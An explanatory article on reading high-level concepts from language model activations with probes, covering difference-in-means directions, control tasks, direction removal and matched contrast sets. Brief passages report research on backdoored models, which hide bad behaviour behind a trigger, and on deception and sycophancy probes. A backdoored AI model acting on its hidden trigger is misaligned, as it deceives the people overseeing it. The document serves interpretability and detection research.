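# Which High-Level Concepts Are Easiest and Hardest to Isolate in Language Model Activations

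## How concepts are read from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain a lot of information about the text, such as its language, its tone, and whether a claim in it is true. Researchers recover this information by training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations. For example, a toxicity probe takes the activations a model computed while processing a comment and estimates whether the comment is toxic.

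"High-level concept" here means a property of meaning, stance or intention, such as whether a statement is true, whether a reply defers to the user, or which rhyme a half-written poem is heading for. This excludes verb tense, grammatical number and the presence of a given word. The literature uses the term more loosely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) counts tense and the choice between French and English as high-level concepts, and defines a concept as any factor that someone could vary without changing anything else. Such a change is much harder to imagine for deference than for the choice between French and English, because deference rarely changes without the wording and the facts changing too.

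### From a sentence to a vector

Take the sentence "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose there are eight here, seven words and the full stop. An embedding layer replaces each token with a vector of several thousand numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write the whole process in one line:

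$$A_1 = E(X), \qquad A_\ell = B_\ell(A_{\ell-1}), \qquad f(X) = R(A_L)$$

$X$ is the sequence of tokens, $E$ the embedding layer, $B_\ell$ the block at layer $\ell$, and $R$ the readout that turns the last layer's numbers into next-word probabilities. Each $A_\ell$ is a table with one row per token, and each row is an activation.

Inside a block, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The activation at a given token and layer is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the vector it probes in the same way. Attention cannot use later tokens, so the activation at "Hanoi"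 cannot depend on whether the sentence is true, because the model has not yet processed "Poland", but the activation at the full stop can.

A language model produces an activation vector for each token at each layer, so an eight-token sentence in a 32-layer model gives 256 vectors, and a researcher usually wants one. To choose one, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each swap moved the model from answering FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps mattered at the city name, at the last word of the claim and the punctuation after it, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at the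 claim's last word and punctuation to represent the truth of the statement. They chose the punctuation mark at layer 15 because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by word, so that claims ending in "China" lay together whether true or false.

The best layer to read from varies by concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex concepts take more layers to form. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in text length and style, which could also explain the different layers.

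### The linear probe

Call the saved vector $h$. A linear probe multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016, on networks that classify images. To fit a probe by logistic regression, a researcher collects examples with the concept ($y=1$) and without it ($y=0$) and finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

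$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + c\,\|w\|^2$$

The first part grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second penalises large weights. A penalty like this is necessary because $h$ often has more entries than there are training examples, in which case some choice of $w$ will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. For the same reason, only the score on examples held out from the fitting is informative.

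The obvious measure of a probe is accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly. Suppose three toxic comments get raw scores ($w \cdot h + b$) of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, and three harmless ones get 0.8, −0.9 and −1.6. With the threshold at zero, the probe misclassifies one toxic comment and one harmless one, so its accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The six comments form nine such pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in eight of them (in the ninth, it scores −0.3 and the non-toxic comment scores 0.8), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. If a new format raised every score by 2, all six comments would score above zero and accuracy would drop to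 50%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.89. This is why Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for comparing probes across datasets. However, a deployed probe needs a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that a threshold chosen earlier still works.

### The difference in means

There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

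$$\Delta\mu = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The score of a new text is $\Delta\mu \cdot h$. No linear probe does better if the activations spread equally in all directions around the two averages, but they usually don't.

In a toy case, activations have only two numbers, and the class averages differ by 2 in both. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. The difference in means, (2, 2), weights both numbers equally although the second is mostly noise. If the two classes are bell-shaped, this direction has an AUROC of about 0.75. Dividing each component by its variance gives the direction (2, 0.125), which gives the noisy number almost no weight and raises the AUROC to about 0.93. The general form of this correction is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, and it is called Fisher's linear discriminant. Under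 the same bell-shaped assumption, and with enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction.

Real activations behave much like the toy example. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between the two extremes by varying $\lambda$ in $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction had a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference in means had 0.60 to 0.89.

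The corrected direction is suited to classification, but it can differ from the direction along which the model represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated property because that improves classification, so its direction no longer matches the truth direction. In their example, the difference in means does match it. Sadeghi and Becker's results from steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, fit this account. When both methods disturbed unrelated text equally, steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21–64% as strongly as steering with the difference in means.

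The difference in means also varies less from sample to sample than probe weights do. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split sentiment data in half by topic, computed a direction from each half and measured how closely the two agreed. Differences in means agreed more closely than probe weights in all 23 comparisons. Neither method guarantees a stable direction, though, and a probe can evidently work without one. For the smallest Gemma 4 model on Yoruba text, the two differences in means were nearly at right angles (a cosine of 0.10, where 1 is identical), yet a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly.

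### Last token or average

The other choice is how to handle a text of many tokens. One can take the activation at the last token, which can carry information from all earlier tokens, or average over all the tokens. For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the result is equivalent to scoring each token and averaging the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its basic probe as an average of per-token scores.

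Whether it is better to average over all tokens or read only the last one depends mostly on where the evidence is in the text. Bajwa and Poesio tested high-stakes probes on real conversations, where the clues may be anywhere. Logistic regression on all tokens reached an AUROC of 0.77, while both last-token probes reached 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, at 0.88 on held-out arithmetic questions. Their sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the final content word, so averaging dilutes the one informative token with a dozen uninformative ones. A third option, attention pooling, learns how much weight to give each token. In one sycophancy example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's answer.

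Other results are similarly mixed. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from averaging over tokens for the language of a text, which every token reflects. Said and colleagues found that last-token sentiment directions were more reproducible in English and Hausa, but neither method was clearly better in Yoruba. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested detectors for environmental, social and governance content in company texts. Using the last token worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content.

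Sometimes the choice is an illusion. If two texts are identical up to their final token, their activations are identical up to there as well, because attention only looks back. Subtract one average from the other and everything cancels except the last-token difference, divided by the length $L$ of the text:

$$\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} = \tfrac{1}{L}\big(h_L^{+} - h_L^{-}\big)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 pairs of true and false claims, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99999. Averaging added only a dependence on length, which is undesirable in a concept detector.

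### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The idea grew out of the word vectors of the early 2010s, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularized the phrase.

Park and colleagues gave it a formal version in 2023. They start from counterfactual pairs, outputs that differ in one concept only, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman) for male and female. A model's last step assigns each word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation for the context and $\gamma(y)$ a fixed vector for the word. For any pair, then,

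$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

A concept such as gender is linearly represented if the differences between the vectors for paired words, such as "king" and "queen", point the same way for every pair. Their common direction then works as a linear probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A fitted probe for gender could also pick up whether the text is French if the French text in its training data were mostly about men, but the direction from word pairs would not. Park and colleagues prove a matching result for steering, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch". They find such directions for a variety of concepts in Llama-2-7B.

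*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs cover only the last layer. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch. The proofs also require single words that carry the concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has none. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal, but the theory still doesn't cover stance or intention.

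Some concepts are directions in a model's activations, but others are not. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. Because it is uninformative to say only that some concepts are directions, Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. One of their examples shows why the definition of the concept matters so much. Linear probes on a small model trained to play the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours".

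### Related methods

Linear probes represent a concept as a single direction in activation space. They require someone to name the concept in advance and label examples of it. Other methods relax one of these two requirements or don't limit a concept to a single direction.

Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, are often interpretable. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports that a widely used set of these autoencoders for the Gemma models took around a billion activations to train, and that a language model then had to name each feature. The concept a researcher wants may not be among the features.

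Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022. The method needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values, but not labels for which statement is true. It looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

Recursive feature machines, the method of Beaglehole and colleagues, need labels, but as few as 64 labeled prompts can be enough. The method fits a nonlinear predictor at each layer and computes which directions in the activations most affect the predictor's output. A final classifier then combines the directions from all layers. In detecting hallucinated answers with Llama-3.1-8B, this scored 93.8%, against 92.8% for logistic regression on the best single layer, a gain that hardly justifies the extra work. The gap was wider, 84.6% against 71.0%, when Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned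 from question answering to general hallucinations.

Newer tools describe an activation in words. Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, and their training requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models together. One describes the activation, the other tries to rebuild it from the description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. The paper's versions recover 60–80% of the variance. The descriptions can get details wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, one may mention a king who is not in the text. They are therefore better for suggesting which concepts to look for than for measuring how well a model separates two concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method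 needs no such training. An agent searches a database of 26 million stored activations for close matches, guesses their common theme and builds a difference-in-means direction to check the guess. On texts that are related to a concept but deliberately avoid it, the method's AUROC was 0.10 higher than an activation oracle's.

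## What it takes to isolate a concept

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 shows that something in the activations varies with the labels. Researchers often describe this as finding the concept in the model, but "finding the concept" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the concept is readable, meaning that a probe can predict it on new examples similar to its training data. Held-out accuracy or AUROC measures this. If nearly every toxic comment in a dataset contains a swear word, a probe that responds only to swearing will score well, but it will also flag "damn, that's good" as toxic.

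Such a probe is not specific. A specific probe responds to the concept but not to its close relatives or to confounds, which are properties that vary together with the concept in a dataset. Testing for specificity requires examples that have the concept or the confound but not both, such as polite insults and friendly swearing.

A concept is transferable if a probe for it still works, without retraining, on new topics, formats or situations. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models in the same way while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A direction could therefore isolate risk-taking well in questionnaire answers but be of little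 use for predicting choices. The experiment tested steering, but a probe for questionnaire answers would probably have the same problem.

Finally, a concept is used if changing its representation changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. To test this, researchers add or remove the concept's direction and compare the effect with that of a random direction of equal size. A probe can transfer well and still fail this test, because a direction that detects a behaviour may not control it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe from a few generic yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and found that it could detect when a backdoored model, one with hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off, was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built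 from the same questions, but it worked no better than random directions. These were not the models Anthropic had tested, and failed steering doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information.

One direction that passes is for the disclaimers that chat models add when someone asks about them ("I'm just an AI"). In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found such a direction in three models. Removing it made the disclaimers rarer and adding it made them more common, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. Readability and use are related. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better on datasets whose positive and negative activations lie further apart. But the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker's results on truthfulness showed.

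### Control tasks and selectivity

Good held-out accuracy can come from memorisation if the same words occur in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probe takes the activation at a word and picks one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. It may succeed because ELMo represents the word's grammatical role, or because the activation identifies the word and the probe has memorised that "bread" is usually a noun.

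To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Bread" might be a preposition throughout. The random tags contain no grammar, so a probe can only do well by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task and define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

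They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full size | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

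The large network beats the full-size linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising, so its high accuracy is poor evidence of what ELMo encodes.

Limiting either kind of probe to ten dimensions makes memorisation harder and lowers real accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a network's numbers during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences each worked at some settings. These last two methods are the relevant ones for most high-level concepts, because a linear probe with a yes-or-no output already uses only one direction.

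Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy would not show that it represents grammar better.

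A control task can therefore reveal that a probe is able to score well by memorising labels word by word, but it can't rule out a confound. The swearing detector from earlier would have high selectivity, because swearing predicts the toxicity labels but not random ones. High selectivity shows that the probe found some regularity beyond a word list, and that regularity may be something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

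Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so comparisons of selectivity between models or layers partly reflect how easy it is to identify words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a strange basis for comparison because it removes all ambiguity from language. A lookup table with no learned parameters would solve it almost perfectly, except for words missing from the training data.

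The random-label control is also hard to apply to properties of whole texts. A probe can learn random tags for words because words recur, but most comments and conversations occur only once. If each text gets its own random label, nothing in the training set helps predict the labels of held-out texts, so the control score will be near chance however much the probe has memorised. A useful control would have to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as topics or templates.

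### Removing a direction

Even a selective probe leaves open whether the model does anything with the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property and measuring the damage. Their model was BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They first fit a linear probe for the property, then subtract from each activation the part that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

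$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Other directions may still encode the property, so the researchers fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too (or several directions, if there are many labels), and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the resulting activations.

Cutting out part of an activation can do harm whatever the part contained. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. With the words visible and nothing removed, BERT predicts 94% of them correctly:

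| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

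The 12-tag result is convincing evidence that BERT uses part of speech, because deleting it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while deleting as many random directions lowers it by less than 5. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy nearly as much.

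Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read from the activations but the model apparently doesn't use. A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information doesn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

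The phrase result depends on the setting, however. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered its score by about 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than random removal did. So if removing linearly readable information does no harm, that shows only that the model does not need it at that point for that task. An earlier layer may already have used the information, or a later layer may recover it from a nonlinear pattern that linear probes miss.

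A deletion that harms performance may have removed correlated properties along with the intended one. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags and almost fully, to 93%, for the 45 tags. It reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so that deletion had evidently removed other information too. Even full recovery doesn't prove that only the intended property was removed, because the labels may help the model compensate for other losses.

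During training, a concept's probe score can stay steady while the importance of its directions to the model's predictions changes greatly. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two small Pythia models. At each stage they measured selectivity and how strongly the error in next-word prediction depended on the directions that the probe reads. For part of speech in the larger model, probe scores rose and stayed high, while this dependence peaked early and then fell.

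### The encoding probe

The controls so far examine one property at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether a probe found grammar or the words that accompany it, and hard to compare scores across properties. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. That doesn't mean the speaker matters more in the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels.

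Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both problems by running the probe backwards. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of known features, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It measures how much of the variation in the activations the features fail to explain, and then repeats the fit with one set of features left out:

$$\text{contribution of } F = U(\text{all features except } F) - U(\text{all features})$$

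Here $U$ is the unexplained share of the variance. Suppose $U$ is 40% with words and grammar together, 43% with words alone, and 55% with grammar alone. Grammar then contributes 3 percentage points and words contribute 15, on the same scale. If grammar were only a by-product of word identity, leaving it out would not increase $U$, no matter how well an ordinary probe could read grammar.

In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, words contributed more than grammar, but grammar added something of its own in every case. The words therefore don't fully explain why grammar is easy to read from these models. A control task can't establish this, because it tests memorisation, not whether grammar contributes anything once the words are known.

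The speech results show that a probe can read a concept accurately even when the concept contributes little to the activations. In the basic wav2vec2 model, speaker identity contributed less than either acoustic features or speech sounds, despite its high probe accuracy. Shen and colleagues also trained a version to recognise speakers. In its top layers, omitting speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained, while omitting speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still read the speech sounds from those layers with reasonable accuracy, since a small part of the activation can be enough for a classifier.

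The method has limits that would matter for a concept like deference. It controls only for the correlated features that researchers include. When two features overlap completely, leaving out either one doesn't worsen the fit, so researchers can't tell from the regression which of them the model represents. A feature's measured contribution also depends on how richly the researcher describes it. For example, Shen and colleagues used a fixed vector for each word, which doesn't capture its meaning in context, so some of what they attribute to grammar could come from contextual meaning. The probe is also observational, so a large contribution does not show that the model uses the feature. A concept with a small contribution could still matter, because a few directions could control an important behaviour.

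### Can one direction have several meanings?

All of these tests except the encoding probe look for directions, on the assumption that each direction has a meaning. John Hewitt, who introduced control tasks with Percy Liang, argues against relying on that assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026). Hewitt takes two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that a longer vector means a more intense version of the same feature. The second is that features combine by addition, so "feedback" plus "informal style" gives informal feedback.

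The first experiment tests whether a vector's length represents the intensity of a concept. Hewitt uses gradient descent to find a single vector $v$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs too much. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ to the activations steers the model for one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Each of the other three strengths steers it for a different task instead. If length represented intensity, the four interventions would produce four degrees of one behaviour, because they all point in the same direction.

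The second experiment examines vector addition. Hewitt finds one vector that steers for one task and another that steers for a second. Their sum steers for an unrelated third task, when it should produce both behaviours or some mixture of them.

Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so one could object that they are artificial and that the hypothesis may still hold for natural directions, such as a difference in means. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, that optimised vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. A direction might count as natural if ordinary text moves activations along it by amounts comparable to those in the experiments. Hewitt's vectors may fail that test, in which case the experiments would show how models respond to unusual inputs rather than how they represent concepts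 when reading text. But many steering experiments also push activations to unusual places, so this defence would also weaken their evidence for the hypothesis.

The experiments do refute the general claim that a direction has one meaning regardless of strength and context. Inferring meaning from steering has another problem, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Many different vectors can produce nearly the same behaviour, so a vector that works is not the only direction for a concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder's features may partly explain this, but the two popular ways of locating a concept still give almost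 completely different results.

Linear probes are still useful despite all this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that activations store features as directions and the claim that a linear probe can recover them. Hewitt's experiments test neither claim directly, because they measure how later layers respond to an added vector, so they don't undermine a probe that detects toxicity on new data. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear.

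*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what individual neurons add to the residual stream on ordinary text. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is compatible with Hewitt's result, since a component can have a clear role on normal inputs while the network responds erratically to artificially designed vectors.

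Hewitt's result therefore matters most for claims that a model uses a concept. Steering at one strength shows only what the vector does at that strength. A better test is to vary the strength, check that the behaviour changes gradually, and look for effects on unrelated behaviour at each strength.

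## How matched contrast sets separate a concept from its companions

Deferential replies are usually polite, envious characters are usually unhappy, and prompts that test language models are often multiple-choice. When a confound like these always accompanies a concept in the training data, a better training algorithm can't separate the two, because nothing in the data shows which one the label refers to. Researchers have to separate them by changing the examples. In a matched contrast set, the positive and negative examples differ in the concept but match in every other feature that could reveal the label, or at least every such feature the researcher thought of.

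### Deference and politeness in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. A blunt refusal to yield has the activation (0, 0). Deference adds (2, 0) and politeness adds (0, 3). In the training set, every deferential reply is polite and every other reply is blunt, so the positive examples all lie at (2, 3) and the negative ones at (0, 0). The difference in means is (2, 3), and its cosine with the true deference direction is

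$$\frac{(2,3)\cdot(1,0)}{\sqrt{2^2+3^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.55$$

Along this direction, the positive examples score 2×2 + 3×3 = 13 and the negative ones score 0, so the midpoint threshold is 6.5. The probe classifies the whole training set correctly, and would do the same on held-out examples from the same source. It fails on the two kinds of reply missing from the training set. A reply that politely refuses to yield scores 9, which is a false positive, and one that bluntly surrenders scores 4, which is a false negative.

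A set that crosses the two properties has equal numbers of all four kinds of reply. Its positive examples average (2, 1.5) and its negative examples average (0, 1.5). The difference in means is (2, 0) because politeness cancels.

| Reply | Activation | Score from the first set (threshold 6.5) | Score from the crossed set (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite surrender | (2, 3) | 13 | 4 |
| Blunt surrender | (2, 0) | 4 (miss) | 4 |
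| Polite refusal | (0, 3) | 9 (false alarm) | 0 |
| Blunt refusal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The difference in means needs more than a few counterexamples. If 90% of the deferential replies and 10% of the others are polite, the direction is (2, 2.4), and the probe still makes both errors. The errors disappear only when the two shares are closer together than about 72% and 28%. Logistic regression with a light penalty on its weights needs fewer counterexamples, because it is fitted to separate the examples, and here the first number alone can do that.

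### Five ways to build the examples

Researchers can't always fill all four cells, and they have several other ways to match examples. The examples in this table are invented.

| Design | Example for deference | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair from one template | "She accepted his correction" and "She ignored his correction" | Topic, length, sentence structure | The swapped word |
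| One text under opposite instructions | The same reply after "Defer to the user" and after "Hold your ground" | Every difference within the reply | The wording of the instructions |
| One prompt with two answers | One question, with an answer that gives in and one that doesn't | Topic and question | Length, style and authorship of the answers |
| Hard negatives | Polite refusals as the negative examples | The property that negatives share with positives | All other differences |
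| Crossed set | Polite and blunt versions of both surrender and refusal | Confounds that the researcher crosses | Confounds that the researcher doesn't cross |

Template pairs match the texts most closely. Fabien, at the auditing organisation SaferAI, studied gender in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, using sentence openings such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". A direction found from English pairs also worked in French, which suggests that it represents more than a single English word. The same approach did poorly on American politics, and Fabien failed to extend it to concepts that are hard to express in near-identical sentences. Deference is probably one of these, since changing one word to make a reply deferential usually changes its factual claim too.

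Some concepts allow an even stricter match. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs questions of the form "Does A cause B?" with "Does B cause A?" Both contain the same words, so counting each word can't separate them.

When the same text is put under opposite instructions, the two versions still differ in the wording of those instructions. Many deception probes use this design, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, traced 70.6% of the variation in their performance to that wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how the wording affects the probe's direction. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing to get 36 directions for each of ten models. Two directions from the same pair of framings had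 a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from different halves of the tasks, while two directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37.

The close match therefore produced a very stable direction, but that direction mostly reflected a particular wording. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings. Agreement was no better at the last token (0.35), which suggests that the low agreement did not come from including the instruction's own tokens in the averages. The remedy is to use many wordings. Noël's most optimistic estimate is that comparing models reliably takes nine pairs of framings, whereas most studies use one.

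Pairing one prompt with two answers requires no special instructions, and many benchmarks already have this form. TruthfulQA, for example, has a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reduced each answer to six numbers, such as its length, its rate of hedging words and its count of negations. A classifier given only these numbers separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, mainly by using negation. This is partly legitimate, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, but it means that a truth probe could do fairly well by detecting denials. The problem is far larger in HaluEval, a benchmark whose invented answers average 11.2 words and whose correct answers average 2.3. There, a classifier using the six numbers reaches an AUROC of 0.973.

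Hard negatives are negative examples that resemble the positive ones. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured their value by training a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into one vector, to place factually equivalent answers close together. Training with negatives from other questions gave an AUROC of 0.705, because the encoder could separate many of them by topic alone. Training with negatives from the same question raised the AUROC to 0.759.

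For probes, the best-known hard negatives are in XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train probes for harmful requests in four models. The probes beat the best text-only baseline by 0.15–0.20 AUROC on kinds of request absent from the training data. But on another benchmark, they flagged 29–42% of requests that sound harmful but are benign. XSTest's safe requests mostly rely on a few devices, such as double meanings and figures of speech, and training on them evidently isn't enough for a probe to classify every kind of alarming request correctly.

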